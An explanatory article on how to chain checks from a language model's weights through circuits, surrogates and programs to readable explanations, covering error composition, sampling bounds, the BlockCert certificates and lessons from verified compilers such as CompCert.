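# End-to-end guarantees for interpretability pipelines: from model weights to readable explanations

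## What steps lie between a model's weights and an explanation people can read?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network arrives at its outputs. A network's behaviour depends on its weights, often billions of numbers that set how strongly one part of the network influences another. Training adjusts these numbers automatically. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, count a network as understood when people can use knowledge of its mechanism to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve another practical goal, such as controlling it. They divide the work into taking the network apart, describing what the parts do and testing the descriptions.

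Researchers rarely get from a model's weights to a readable description in one step. They build intermediate objects, each easier to work with than the one before, and anyone who reads the final description relies on all of them. Each of these objects, from a wiring diagram to an English sentence, is an artifact. A link is a step from one artifact to the next, together with the claim that the two match in some stated sense. An interpretability pipeline is a sequence of links. An end-to-end guarantee would let someone who reads the last artifact draw justified conclusions about the first.

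### What a transformer computes

Most language models are transformers, which take text split into tokens (words, pieces of words, punctuation marks) and predict the next token. A transformer first turns each token into a list of numbers. Every layer then takes its input from these lists and adds its result back to them. The running total at each position in the text is called the residual stream, and a single entry in it is called a channel.

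Attention layers move information between positions. Each one contains several attention heads, and each head uses its weights to compute a query, a key and a value for every position. The head then compares queries with keys:

A = softmax(QKᵀ / √d)

Q and K collect the queries and keys for all positions, d is the length of each key, and the softmax function turns each row of scores into positive shares that add up to one. The head copies values between positions in proportion to these shares. MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers come between the attention layers and work on one position at a time. Each neuron in an MLP layer takes a weighted sum of channels, applies a simple nonlinear function and contributes the result to the residual stream. At the end, the model converts the stream into logits, one score for every token in its vocabulary. The token with the highest logit is the model's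 top prediction.

Single neurons and attention heads tend to respond to several unrelated things, as Sharkey and colleagues explain, so labeling each one mostly fails to explain the model. Interpretability pipelines therefore use simpler artifacts as an intermediate step.

### Closing a quotation mark

In Python, a string must close with the same type of quote mark that opened it, single or double. A model that writes Python code has to get this right, and the behaviour is simple enough to trace through a whole pipeline.

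The weights come from *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI researchers. They trained small transformers on Python code and forced almost all the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. In their quote task, a string opens right after a bracket, with the token `("` or `('`, and the model has to choose between closing the string with `")` and `')`.

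The first step goes from the model to a circuit, a subgraph of the network's computation that supposedly produces the behaviour. Researchers find it by ablating parts of the network and checking whether the behaviour survives, which is called pruning. Ablating a part means overwriting its activity with something uninformative, such as zero, an average or a value taken from another input. Gao and colleagues used the average over the training text. They used an optimisation procedure to search for the smallest set of parts that kept the average loss on the task at 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of roughly 86 percent on the right token. For the quotes task, 12 nodes (single neurons or channels) and 9 edges (single nonzero weights) remained after some tidying by hand.

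People can read a circuit of this size. In the earliest MLP layer, one neuron detects an opening quote of either kind, and a second has a positive activation for double quotes and a negative one for single quotes. An attention head in a much later layer uses the first neuron as its key and the second as its value, so it finds the opening quote and copies its type to the final position, where it raises the logit of the matching closing token.

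The pruning procedure, though, rewarded success on the task rather than agreement with the full model. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, pruned similar models on a nonsense task, in which the model had to continue "when leo went to the woods," with "is" and the same sentence about a girl with "when". About 30 nodes were enough for over 95 percent accuracy. No sensible model does this, so the pruning must have built the behaviour from parts that served other purposes. Drori ablated nodes to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues ablated them to the mean, so the result does not carry over directly to Gao and colleagues' quote circuit. They have some evidence in its favour, since across their tasks, deleting the circuit from an otherwise intact model badly damaged performance. They also concede that mean ablation is an imperfect test, and that a stricter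 one, with values drawn from other inputs, was much harder to pass.

The next step is to train a surrogate, a simpler model that stands in for the circuit and is easier for automatic provers to handle. The circuit still contains attention, which multiplies variable quantities by one another and passes them through exponentials, and provers handle these operations badly. In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) therefore trained a small network of ReLU units to imitate the circuit. A ReLU unit returns its input when that is positive and zero otherwise, so the whole network consists of straight-line pieces. According to an earlier announcement of the method on the forum Hacker News, *Show HN* (2026), the surrogate has to match the circuit on every input in a bounded set, typically sequences of 5 to 10 tokens over a small alphabet. However, the surrogate need not share the circuit's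 internal steps, and most real Python code lies outside the bounded set.

A search procedure then looks for a short program with the same behaviour, built from stock pieces such as counters, toggles and small state machines. For the quote task a program might look like this:

```
def closing_quote(tokens):
    opener = None
    for t in tokens:
        if t in ['("', "('"]:
            opener = t
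    return '")' if opener == '("' else "')"
```

Anyone who knows a little Python can follow the program, and anyone can run it. *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (Hayes, Li and Andreas, 2026) describes programs as a middle ground between billions of weights and natural language, because a program is readable and can also replace the component it describes. However, the program returns only the final choice, without the circuit's graded scores that show how close the decision was. It also has behavior that doesn't come from the circuit. If a text has no opening quote, the program returns a single quote because its last line has to return something.

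The last artifact is a sentence that describes the algorithm in plain terms. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) explains that the model can remember which kind of quote opened the string and reproduce it at the end. Readers don't need to know programming to understand this, but the sentence refers to strings in general and doesn't mention that the prompts behind it all opened a string immediately after a bracket.

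How well a description works can also depend on the language available for writing it. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) had a language model write a short Python test, with a one-line English label, describing when a single weight matters. They scored each test on a scale where 1 means it accounts for the weight's entire effect. One weight from the quote circuit scored −0.98 when the test could use only the current token, and +0.83 when it could look back up to eight tokens. Even the better description covers only *when* the weight matters, not what it computes.

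### The five parts of a link

"The circuit matches the model" is too vague to check. A link becomes a definite claim once someone has named the two artifacts, the relation that should hold between them, the declared domain (the set of inputs the claim covers, fixed before the check), the tolerance and the evidence. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, give a definition of a reliable circuit that contains nearly all of this in one line:

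for every z in Z: ‖f_C(z | rest = α) − f_G(z)‖ ≤ δ

Here f_G is the full model, and f_C is the circuit with everything outside it held at the fixed values α. The relation is closeness of outputs, Z is the domain, and δ is the tolerance. A verification program supplies the evidence. The choice of α is part of the circuit's description, because the same nodes can give different answers when the values around them change.

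For the quote pipeline the parts look like this.

| Link | Relation | Declared domain | Tolerance | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model to circuit | circuit predicts the right closing quote | prompts of the quote task | average loss of 0.15 | sample |
| Circuit to surrogate | same choice of quote | short sequences, small alphabet | none | exhaustive check |
| Surrogate to program | same choice of quote | the same sequences | none | proof, or a counterexample |
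| Program to sentence | sentence describes the program | unstated | unstated | a person's reading |

Changing any one entry, such as the artifacts being compared, changes the claim. If the surrogate is a poor copy of the circuit, a proof that the program agrees with the surrogate establishes nothing about the circuit.

Whether a circuit matches the full model depends on which relation between them is claimed. Suppose the model gives the double quote a logit of 9 and the single quote a logit of 1, while the circuit gives them 2 and 1. Both rank the double quote higher, but if these were the only two options, the model would give it a probability above 99.9 percent and the circuit about 73 percent. The circuit would therefore match the model's choice but not its probabilities. The model might also give some third token a higher logit than either quote, which a comparison restricted to the two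 quotes would not reveal. Even if the circuit and the model give the same answers, they may compute them differently. Researchers use "faithfulness" for matching behaviour and for matching inner workings, so a claim of faithfulness has to specify which one it concerns.

The domain can matter more than anything else. A prompt with one opening quote is easy for both the program and the attention head. When there are two earlier openers of different kinds, the program picks the later one, but a head that responds to every opener may split its attention between them. Drori measured how badly a circuit can fail outside its domain, using a task where a pronoun must match the gender of the first of two names. Every prompt used for pruning had one male and one female name, so matching the first name's gender worked just as well as taking the opposite of the second's. The model was right on 81 percent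 of prompts with two names of the same gender, so it could not have relied on the second rule. Pruning often found a circuit that used the second rule and failed on nearly all of these same-gender prompts.

The programs that Hayes and colleagues generated for attention heads are approximations. The attention patterns of a head and its best program overlapped by an average of 69 percent in GPT-2 and 79 percent in the larger Llama-3B, where 100 percent means identical patterns. That fit is good enough for a survey of what heads do, but a guarantee would have to state a tolerance. A claim of exact agreement would be false for such a program, even if it roughly describes many heads.

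### Sample, enumeration and proof

Evidence for a link can be of three kinds. One is testing on a sample, which means running both artifacts on some of the inputs in the domain. Somani found a quote circuit in a GPT-2-sized model, but the circuit failed on one of 512 fresh prompts. Even a perfect score on 512 random prompts would have shown, with 95 percent confidence, only that the failure rate was below about 0.6 percent for prompts drawn in the same way.

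Exhaustive enumeration runs both artifacts on every input in a finite domain, which shows whether they always agree. This is practical when the domain is small. For example, three symbols and lengths of 5 to 10 give 88,452 sequences, which a computer can go through quickly. But most of the sparse models in the OpenAI study accept up to 256 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, so the number of possible full-length inputs has 848 digits.

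A proof covers all inputs by reasoning about them together. The usual tool is an SMT solver (for "satisfiability modulo theories"), a program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions can all hold at once. To prove that two artifacts agree, one gives the solver the opposite statement, that some input exists on which they differ. Say a surrogate answers "double" whenever 2x − 5 is above zero, and a program answers "double" whenever x is at least 3. The solver receives three lines:

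1. x is a whole number from 0 to 10
2. S means 2x − 5 > 0, and P means x ≥ 3
3. S and P differ

Line 3 could be satisfied in two ways. If S holds and P does not, x must be a whole number above 2.5 and below 3, and there is none. If P holds and S does not, x must be at least 3 and at most 2.5, which is impossible. The solver therefore returns "unsatisfiable", which amounts to a proof that the two rules agree on the whole domain. If the domain is widened to all real numbers from 0 to 10, the same two rules no longer agree everywhere, and the solver returns a counterexample such as x = 2.7.

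ReLU networks suit a solver because each unit has only two cases, both simple arithmetic. On a small finite domain, the solver has little advantage over enumeration. Each task in Somani's smallest experiments had 128 inputs, so running them all was enough to compare the answers. The solver becomes necessary when a claim covers a continuous range, such as every slight change to a circuit's internal numbers, because the cases can't all be listed. It can also reveal flaws in a plausible explanation, as it did with the first program Somani proposed for the quote circuit.

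A person who reads that "the model remembers the opening quote and repeats it at the end" has not seen the program, the surrogate or the weights. Four links connect that sentence to the weights, and they differ in relation, domain and kind of evidence. If someone has checked every link, what does the reader know about the model?

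## When do checks on separate steps add up to a guarantee for the whole?

Checks on every link support a conclusion about the model only if the claims fit together. How they combine depends on what each artifact receives as input. In the quote pipeline, the model, the circuit, the surrogate and the program all receive the same prompt, so their outputs can be compared directly, and errors along the pipeline add. Other pipelines rebuild a network's internals one layer at a time. The replacement for the tenth layer then receives the output of the first nine replacements, including their errors, which later layers can magnify.

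### Artifacts that answer the same prompts

Exact agreement passes along a chain. Somani writes the links from circuit to surrogate and from surrogate to program as two equations:

for every x in D: d(S, x) = d(C, x)

for every x in D: P(x) = d(S, x)

C is the circuit, S is the surrogate, d(F, x) is the answer that F ranks highest on input x, and P(x) is the program's answer. If one check shows that d(S, x) = d(C, x) for every input x in a set D, and another shows that P(x) = d(S, x) for every x in D, then P(x) = d(C, x), so the program and the circuit agree on all of D. Both checks have to cover every input in the same D. If one covered sequences of 5 to 8 tokens and the other 7 to 10, the conclusion would hold only for lengths 7 and 8.

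The model doesn't appear in these equations. In the quote pipeline, the link from model to circuit uses a different relation, an average loss measured against the right answer, which gives only a weak bound on how often the two choose differently. When the circuit chooses the wrong quote, it assigns the right one a probability of at most one half, so its loss is at least ln 2, or about 0.69. An average loss of 0.15 therefore allows wrong choices on up to 0.15/0.69, or 22 percent, of the prompts. If the model is wrong on 1 percent, the model and circuit may disagree on up to 23 percent.

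When the outputs are numbers, a link can allow a tolerance, and worst-case errors add by the triangle inequality:

|M(x) − S(x)| ≤ |M(x) − C(x)| + |C(x) − S(x)|

If the circuit's logits always stay within 0.3 of the model's, and the surrogate's logits within 0.1 of the circuit's, then the surrogate's logits stay within 0.4 of the model's. This bound applies to each input separately, so again it covers only inputs in both domains.

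Disagreement rates add too. Suppose the circuit and the model choose differently on 1 percent of prompts, and the surrogate and the circuit choose differently on 2 percent. The surrogate can differ from the model only on prompts where at least one of these pairs disagrees, which is at most 3 percent of prompts (the union bound). The true rate may be lower because both pairs may disagree on the same prompt. If only two answers are possible, the surrogate and the model agree on such a prompt.

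Both rates have to come from the same distribution of prompts. If someone measured the 2 percent on random short sequences and a reader cares about real Python code, all of the real code could fall within that 2 percent. If no input is more than k times as common in real code as in the random sample, the rate on real code is at most k times 2 percent. At k = 50 this limit is 100 percent, so it guarantees nothing.

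### From close scores to the same choice

The program returns a choice and no logits, so a chain that starts with tolerances on logits has to convert them into a guarantee about the choice at some point. Whether it can do so depends on the margin, the gap between the top logit and the second-highest. If every logit may move by up to d, the top one can fall by d while the second rises by d, which shrinks the gap by 2d. The choice is therefore guaranteed to stay the same only if the margin exceeds 2d. With logits of 3.0 and 2.5, a tolerance of 0.2 leaves 2.8 against 2.7 in the worst case, but a tolerance of 0.3 allows 2.7 against 2.8, which changes the choice.

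*Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024), a study of how to prove that two networks behave alike, treats ε-equivalence and Top-1 equivalence as separate properties. Two networks are ε-equivalent if their outputs differ by at most ε on every input in a set, and Top-1 equivalent if they always rank the same class first. A pair of networks can have either property without the other.

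A model's confidence gives a lower limit on its margin. If it assigns its choice a probability of at least δ, with δ at least one half, then all the alternatives together get at most 1 − δ. The ratio of two probabilities is e raised to the difference of their logits, so the margin is at least

ln(δ / (1 − δ))

At 86 percent confidence, the margin is at least 1.8, so errors that total less than 0.9 per logit along the chain can't change the choice. At 99 percent, the margin is at least 4.6, and the limit on total error per logit rises to 2.3.

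Teuber and colleagues argue that pruning always changes a network's behaviour somewhere, so full agreement over a large domain is typically impossible to prove. They instead ask for agreement on every input where the reference network's confidence is at least δ.

Agreement on confident inputs at each step does not guarantee agreement from end to end. Suppose the circuit agrees with the model wherever the model is at least 90 percent confident, and the surrogate agrees with the circuit wherever the circuit is at least 90 percent confident. On some prompt, the model may be 95 percent confident and the circuit only 60 percent. The circuit still agrees with the model there, but the surrogate may not agree with the circuit. An end-to-end guarantee requires both agreements to hold wherever the *model* is confident.

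### One sampled link in a chain of proofs

The link from model to circuit often rests on tests, even when solvers have proved the later links. If a link fails on a share p of prompts, n independent prompts all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. That probability drops below 5 percent once p exceeds roughly 3/n, because ln 0.05 is about −3. So 300 prompts without a failure support a failure rate below 1 percent, with 95 percent confidence. Supporting a rate below one in a million takes 3 million prompts without a failure.

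If every other link has an exact proof on a domain that contains these prompts, then 3/n is also the bound for the whole chain. The proofs add no failures, but they don't rule out failures in the remaining link. With one failure in 512, the bound for Somani's quote circuit is about 0.9 percent, compared with 0.6 percent if there had been none.

The prompts used to test a circuit also have to be different from those used to select it. Somani used 256 prompts to select a circuit for a related task, choosing between a square and a curly closing bracket, and the circuit was right on all of them. On 256 new prompts it failed 9 times, a rate of 3.5 percent. The original result would have put the failure rate below 1.2 percent if the prompts had been a fair sample, but they weren't, because the search had picked the circuit partly for doing well on them.

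With several sampled links, the chances that a bound is wrong also add up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) credits Patrick Suppes with the general rule that the uncertainty of a valid argument's conclusion is at most the sum of the uncertainties of its premises. If the premises are consistent and the argument needs each of them, the uncertainty can equal that sum. For four sampled links, an overall confidence of 95 percent requires 98.75 percent for each. This raises the bound for a single link from 3/n to about 4.4/n, and the bound for the chain to 17.5/n.

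It is more efficient to run all the artifacts on the *same* n fresh prompts. If no link fails on any of them, the model and the program have agreed n times, and the 3/n bound applies to the whole chain. Comparing only the model and the program could give the same bound, but it would give no evidence about whether the program works the way the model does.

Doubts of other kinds, such as whether a sample was representative, add in the same way. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies this rule to safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. In one worked example, the doubts about the individual claims summed to more than 1, so the guaranteed confidence in the conclusion was zero. Multiplying the confidences gave a small positive number, but this is justified only if the doubts are independent. For twenty claims each held with 95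 percent confidence, adding the doubts gives a guaranteed confidence of zero, while multiplying the confidences gives 36 percent.

### Replacing a network block by block

A transformer passes its residual stream through a stack of blocks, each usually made of an attention layer and an MLP layer. Suppose someone replaces every block Bᵢ with a surrogate Sᵢ. Let xᵢ be the stream that enters block i in the original network and yᵢ the stream that enters it in the rebuilt one. After the block, the two networks differ by

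‖Sᵢ(yᵢ) − Bᵢ(xᵢ)‖ ≤ ‖Sᵢ(yᵢ) − Sᵢ(xᵢ)‖ + ‖Sᵢ(xᵢ) − Bᵢ(xᵢ)‖

The first term on the right is the old error after its passage through the surrogate. The second is the new error, which the surrogate makes even on a perfect input. How much the old error can grow depends on the surrogate's Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which a function can enlarge a difference between two inputs. Write Lᵢ for this constant, εᵢ for the largest new error and eᵢ for the error on arrival. Then

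eᵢ₊₁ ≤ Lᵢeᵢ + εᵢ

Both networks start from the same input, so e₀ is zero. Three blocks give:

- after block 0: ε₀
- after block 1: L₁ε₀ + ε₁
- after block 2: L₂L₁ε₀ + L₂ε₁ + ε₂

In general, the bound on the final error is the sum, over all blocks, of each block's own error times the Lipschitz constants of all later blocks. If each of three blocks adds an error of 0.01 and has a Lipschitz constant of 2, the final error is at most 0.07. If the constants are 1, the bound is 0.03, the sum of the three blocks' own errors.

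Constants of 1 are hard to get in transformers. The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) gives two relevant rules. When one function is applied after another, the constant of the result is at most the product of their constants, and when two functions are added, it is at most the sum. Because a transformer layer adds its result to the stream, a layer with constant K can enlarge an error by a factor of up to 1 + K. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (Newhouse, Hess and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a layer that returns its input unchanged. The layer's own constant is 1, but adding its output to the stream doubles everything, including errors. Twenty-two such layers multiply an error by about 4 million.

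The derivation measures each new error at xᵢ, the stream of the *original* model. *Activation Sensitivity as a Unifying Principle for Post-Training Quantization* (2026) sets up a similar bound in the same way for quantization (storing a model's weights with fewer digits). Measuring errors at this point is convenient because one can record the original model's activity once and test every surrogate on it separately. But these tests don't measure how a surrogate behaves when its input already contains errors from other surrogates.

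*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) distinguishes three ways to test replacements for MLP layers. Researchers can give each replacement the clean residual stream from the original model, give it the stream that already contains errors from earlier replacements, or replace only a single layer. The three tests would give similar results only if the replacements reproduced each layer's computation exactly.

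### BlockCert

*BlockCert* (Andric, 2025) applied the blockwise bound to the language models GPT-2 small, TinyLlama (1.1 billion weights) and Llama-3.2-3B. For each block, the software records the stream going in and coming out on a set of prompts, builds a surrogate and writes a certificate, a record that lets other people repeat the check.

The surrogates in these experiments are copies of the model's blocks. Andric transferred each block's weights into a standard file format, without pruning or retraining, and ran them with a separate Python interpreter. The only errors come from numerical differences between the two implementations. The copies are no easier to understand than the original blocks, so the experiments test the method for tracking errors rather than an explanation of the model.

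A certificate lists the model, the block, the prompts, the thresholds and the measured errors. It also contains SHA-256 hashes, which are digital fingerprints that change if anyone alters the files. A verification tool compares the fingerprints and recomputes the measurements. For the larger models, a block typically passes if it meets two conditions:

- The surrogate reproduces the stream to within 0.01 for at least 94 percent of tokens.
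- Tokens whose loss barely changes account for at least 90 percent of the original model's total loss.

The certificate lists the largest error, but the conditions for certification do not include a limit on it. A certified block could therefore be far off on up to 6 percent of tokens.

Andric proved the composition bound in Lean 4, a proof assistant that checks every step of a mathematical argument. The proof shows that if each surrogate stays within its error bound on all inputs, and if the Lipschitz constants hold, then the total error stays within the sum. The certificates do not establish the first condition, because they give only the largest errors seen on a few prompts. For TinyLlama, the larger of two sets had ten prompts, with 251 tokens in all. The theorem isn't needed for those prompts, since running both networks shows directly how far apart they are. It would be valuable for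 untried prompts, but the certificates don't provide error bounds for them. Andric acknowledges this and describes the certificates as evidence restricted to the recorded data.

Within those limits, the copies did well. On GPT-2's first block, the average error was about two ten-millionths. The weakest copy among TinyLlama's 22 blocks was block 15, which reproduced about 94.5 percent of tokens to within 0.01. That share fell to 91 percent on a prompt full of phrases that tend to trigger safety behaviour. A TinyLlama rebuilt entirely from copies had a perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text) of 253.16 on the ten prompts, within 0.00006 of the original. On a handful of further questions, it always chose the same next token as the original. The streams inside the networks drifted further apart than these results suggest, with the largest difference at any layer and token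 reaching about 2.13 in a replay with copied blocks.

BlockCert gives the ingredients of the theoretical bound for five of the 22 blocks:

| Block | Error ε | Attention bound | MLP bound | Bound for the whole block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0020 | 570 | 1,100 | 600,000 |
| 5 | 0.0066 | 150 | 1,300 | 210,000 |
| 10 | 0.011 | 120 | 1,500 | 180,000 |
| 15 | 0.024 | 100 | 1,600 | 160,000 |
| 20 | 0.041 | 260 | 1,900 | 490,000 |

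The last column is roughly the MLP bound times one plus the attention bound. To see what it implies, take the error of 0.002 at block 0 and carry it through the four later blocks in the table:

0.002 × 210,000 × 180,000 × 160,000 × 490,000 ≈ 6 × 10¹⁸

The observed maximum was 2.13. This calculation also omits 17 of the 21 blocks after block 0 and every error that arises after block 0. If the missing blocks had bounds of similar size, the result would exceed 10¹⁰⁰.

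Even this enormous number isn't strictly a bound, because the MLP figures hold only for inputs inside a ball of radius 1, and the product already allows an error of 420 after block 5 alone. The true maximum errors may also be higher than the error column shows. BlockCert presents the column as the worst case per token, but its text also gives the values for blocks 5 and 15 as *mean* errors.

Another experiment shows how much an error grows in practice. Andric scaled the output of block 15's MLP layer down to a third, hoping to make TinyLlama refuse harmful requests more often. By a simple keyword test, the edited model refused 3 of 12 harmful requests, where the original had refused none, and it still answered the harmless ones. The edit shifted the stream by up to 4.26 at block 15 and by up to 42.23 at the end of the network. This is about tenfold growth over the six remaining blocks, or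 a factor of about 1.5 per block if the growth was even, whereas the theoretical factor for block 20 alone is 490,000. But tenfold is not an upper limit, because the experiment tested only one edit on a small set of prompts, and an error in another direction might grow much more.

### Why the worst case is so far from the measurements

Attention is part of the problem. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) proves that standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant if its inputs can be arbitrarily large. Attention scores are computed by multiplying vectors from different positions, so when the other vectors are huge, a tiny change at one position can shift its attention from one token to another and drastically change the output. Any finite bound for an attention layer therefore has to assume a limit on the size of its inputs.

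One remedy is to train a model to have small constants from the start. Newhouse and colleagues did this with transformers of 145 million weights, after changing the attention formula and removing the normalisation layers. A model with a total bound below 10 predicted the next token correctly 21 percent of the time, compared with 39.4 percent for an ordinary model. To match the ordinary model, they had to let the bound rise to 10²⁶⁴. But the largest activation they observed in that model across 393,000 tokens was 160, so it too stayed far below its theoretical worst case.

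The other cause is the multiplication. A product of Lipschitz constants describes an error that points, at every block, in the direction that block stretches most, which real errors seldom do. *Decomposable-Net* (2019), a study of compressed image classifiers, found that a network's measured constant was much smaller than the product of its layers' constants. *Why Does Post-Training Quantization Work?* (2026) reports that in quantized transformers, the new error from each block tends to point against the error already in the residual stream, so the two partly cancel.

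*Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models* (2026) separates the error each block introduces from the error it inherits, and measures how strongly the block passes on the inherited error. The formula has the same form as the one derived above, with measured gains in place of Lipschitz constants. These gains give a realistic estimate of the error on text similar to what was tested, but they don't rule out a larger error on an unusual prompt where the blocks' errors reinforce each other.

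Teuber and colleagues use differential verification, which still proves a bound for every input in a region but avoids some of the looseness of Lipschitz bounds. It passes the region through two networks in step and computes, at every layer, a set that contains all possible differences between them. Unlike a Lipschitz constant, this set preserves signs, so differences can cancel. Suppose a layer doubles an inherited difference of +0.1 and its own altered weights contribute −0.15. The difference is then 0.05, while adding the magnitudes would give 0.35. On pruned networks that classify particle jets for CERN, their tool was typically more than 300 times as fast as a leading general-purpose verifier. It handles feed-forward ReLU networks but not attention.

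If someone does obtain a usable bound for a rebuilt network, that network becomes an ordinary link in a longer chain. It takes the same prompts as the original, so its error adds to the errors of the links that follow. The error still has to clear the test of the margin, and for this Somani gives an exact rule that applies when no normalisation comes after the last layer. If every channel of the final stream may shift by up to ε, the choice of token y over token t is safe as long as

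margin > ε × Σ|u_y − u_t|

where u_y and u_t are the weights that turn the stream into the two logits, and the sum runs over all channels. With 768 channels and weights that differ by 0.1 on average, a shift of 0.01 per channel could use up a margin of 0.77. BlockCert's certificates don't include margins, so its figure of 2.13 does not settle whether the rebuilt model always makes the same choices.

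Surrogates that are simpler than the original have less support than these copies. Many interpretability researchers replace an MLP layer with a transcoder, a network trained to imitate the layer using only a few active units at a time, and then measure how strongly one unit influences another. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that these influences are facts about the transcoder and hold for the model only as far as the imitation is accurate. No bound on the imitation error carries through to the measured influences.

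## Is it better to check each result or to verify the tool that produced it?

Every link in the pipeline needs evidence that it is correct. People can check each artifact a tool produces, or they can prove once that the tool always produces correct artifacts. Compiler researchers have faced this choice for decades. A compiler translates the source code that programmers write into the machine code that a processor runs, in steps called passes, which communicate through intermediate languages. If the compiler changes what the program does, a proof that the source code is correct no longer guarantees that the machine code is correct. An interpretability pipeline goes the other way, from something unreadable to something readable, but it also depends on every step preserving the meaning.

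### How often compilers go wrong

In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) tested compilers with Csmith, which generates random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the executables and compared the outputs. If one output differed from the rest, the compiler behind it was probably at fault.

"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" reports more than 325 new bugs found over three years in 11 compilers, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, two widely used open-source compilers. Every compiler tested sometimes produced wrong machine code without any warning. For example, one version of GCC compiled a comparison of 1 with 255 so that 1 came out larger. Cautious programmers often turn off the optimisation passes that make code faster, but 11 of the wrong-code bugs in GCC and LLVM appeared even then.

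Tests like these cover only particular runs of particular programs. They would also miss an error that all the compilers shared, although Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated compilers make the same mistake.

### Translation validation and proof-carrying code

In 1998, Amir Pnueli, Michael Siegel and Eli Singerman proposed translation validation, which checks a compiler's output after every run. A separate program, the validator, compares the output with the input and tries to prove that they match. If it can't, compilation stops. Necula (2000) applied the method to GCC, without any help from the compiler, and tested it on programs as large as the Linux kernel. Building a practical validator took about as much effort as writing a single compiler pass.

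Necula's validator relied on symbolic execution, which runs code on symbols instead of numbers. Tristan and Leroy (2008), in *Formal verification of translation validators*, explain the idea with two instructions:

```
z := x + y
t := z × y
```

If x and y start as x₀ and y₀, then z ends up as x₀ + y₀, and t as (x₀ + y₀) × y₀. If a compiler rearranges the code and every variable still ends up with the same expression, the two versions agree for all starting values. With 32-bit numbers, this one comparison covers 2⁶⁴ pairs of starting values.

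Comparing final values is not quite enough. Code that divides x by zero and then sets x to 1 has the same final expression as code that only sets x to 1, but the first crashes. Tristan and Leroy's validators therefore also record which operations each version performs, and reject a new version if it contains an operation that the old one lacked.

The reverse change is allowed. If the source code divides by zero and never uses the result, a compiler may delete the division, even though this removes a crash. Compiler researchers call this one-way relation refinement. The new version may do only what the old version permitted. In the quote pipeline, the closest counterpart is a prompt outside the declared domain, where the program may return anything without breaking the claim. As with exact agreement, if every pass is a refinement, the whole compilation is one too.

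In proof-carrying code, which Necula introduced in 1997, the compiler delivers machine code together with a proof that the code has some property, such as never accessing memory it isn't allowed to use. The recipient only has to run a small checker on the proof, and doesn't need to trust the compiler or the sender. BlockCert's certificates have a similar purpose, but they contain measurements on recorded prompts rather than a proof.

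A proof that machine code is memory-safe doesn't show that it matches the source, because memory-safe code can still compute the wrong answer.

### CompCert

A verified compiler comes with a proof that covers every program it accepts. Leroy, in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* (2009), states the property as follows:

for every S and C: if Comp(S) = C, then S ≈ C

S is a source program, C is the compiled code, and S ≈ C means that C preserves the meaning of S. The compiler may also report an error, in which case the theorem doesn't apply. Leroy points out that a compiler that always reports an error would count as verified, even though it would be useless. The proof rules out silent mistakes, but testing has to show whether the compiler can compile the programs people care about.

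Leroy's compiler, CompCert, translates a large subset of C in 14 passes through 8 intermediate languages. The compiler and its proof fill 42,000 lines in Coq, a proof assistant comparable to Lean, and took about three person-years. Of these lines, 14 percent define what the compiler does, 10 percent specify the languages, and 76 percent are proof. On a small set of test programs, CompCert's code ran 12 percent slower than GCC's at a standard optimisation level.

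Yang and colleagues spent about six years of processor time trying to break CompCert. In the optimising passes, where every other compiler had bugs, they found no wrong-code errors. They did find errors at both ends:

- Six bugs were in the front end, which reads the C code and which the proof did not cover. One of them made a test of whether −1 is at most 1 come out false.
- Two more came from the formal description of the processor, which omitted a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction. CompCert produced instructions that broke the limit, and another program caught them later.

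Leroy had already listed the front end and the description of the processor among the things a user has to trust.

Regehr, a co-author of the Csmith study, later ran a million random programs through CompCert 2.0 and another million through version 2.1 without finding a bug. The second million revealed no bugs in GCC or Clang (LLVM's C compiler) either. By the 3/n rule, a million passes support a failure rate below about three in a million for each of the three compilers on programs of that kind. Only CompCert has a proof that also covers programs unlike the random ones.

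### An unverified translator with a verified validator

A validator can have bugs as well, and one of them might hide a matching bug in the compiler. Tristan and Leroy's solution was to prove the *validator* correct:

for every S and C: if Validate(S, C) = true, then S ≈ C

They then combined it with a compiler about which nobody had proved anything:

```
def safe_compile(S):
    C = compile(S)
    if C is not None and validate(S, C):
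        return C
    return None    # report an error
```

Suppose a function compiles a program S to C and returns C only if a verified validator accepts the pair. Any C it returns is then equivalent to S (S ≈ C), which is the same guarantee a verified compiler gives. Tristan and Leroy call this theorem trivial, but it means the compiler can be a black box. It may use heuristics or random guesses, and it may sometimes be wrong, because the validator rejects incorrect results.

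Checking each result saves work when an answer is easier to check than to find. The CompCert compiler uses this method to assign a program's many temporary values to the processor's few registers. Values that conflict can't share a register, so the task is like colouring a map without giving neighbouring countries the same colour. Finding a good colouring is hard, but checking one only requires comparing each pair of neighbours. CompCert leaves the search to unverified code and checks the result with a small verified program.

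Verified validators aren't always small, though. Tristan and Leroy's two validators for compiler passes that reorder instructions took one person-year and about 11,000 lines of Coq, a quarter as many as CompCert itself. One validator caught a bug in their first version of a pass. Validation usually took about as long to run as the pass, but roughly ten times as long on an encryption program.

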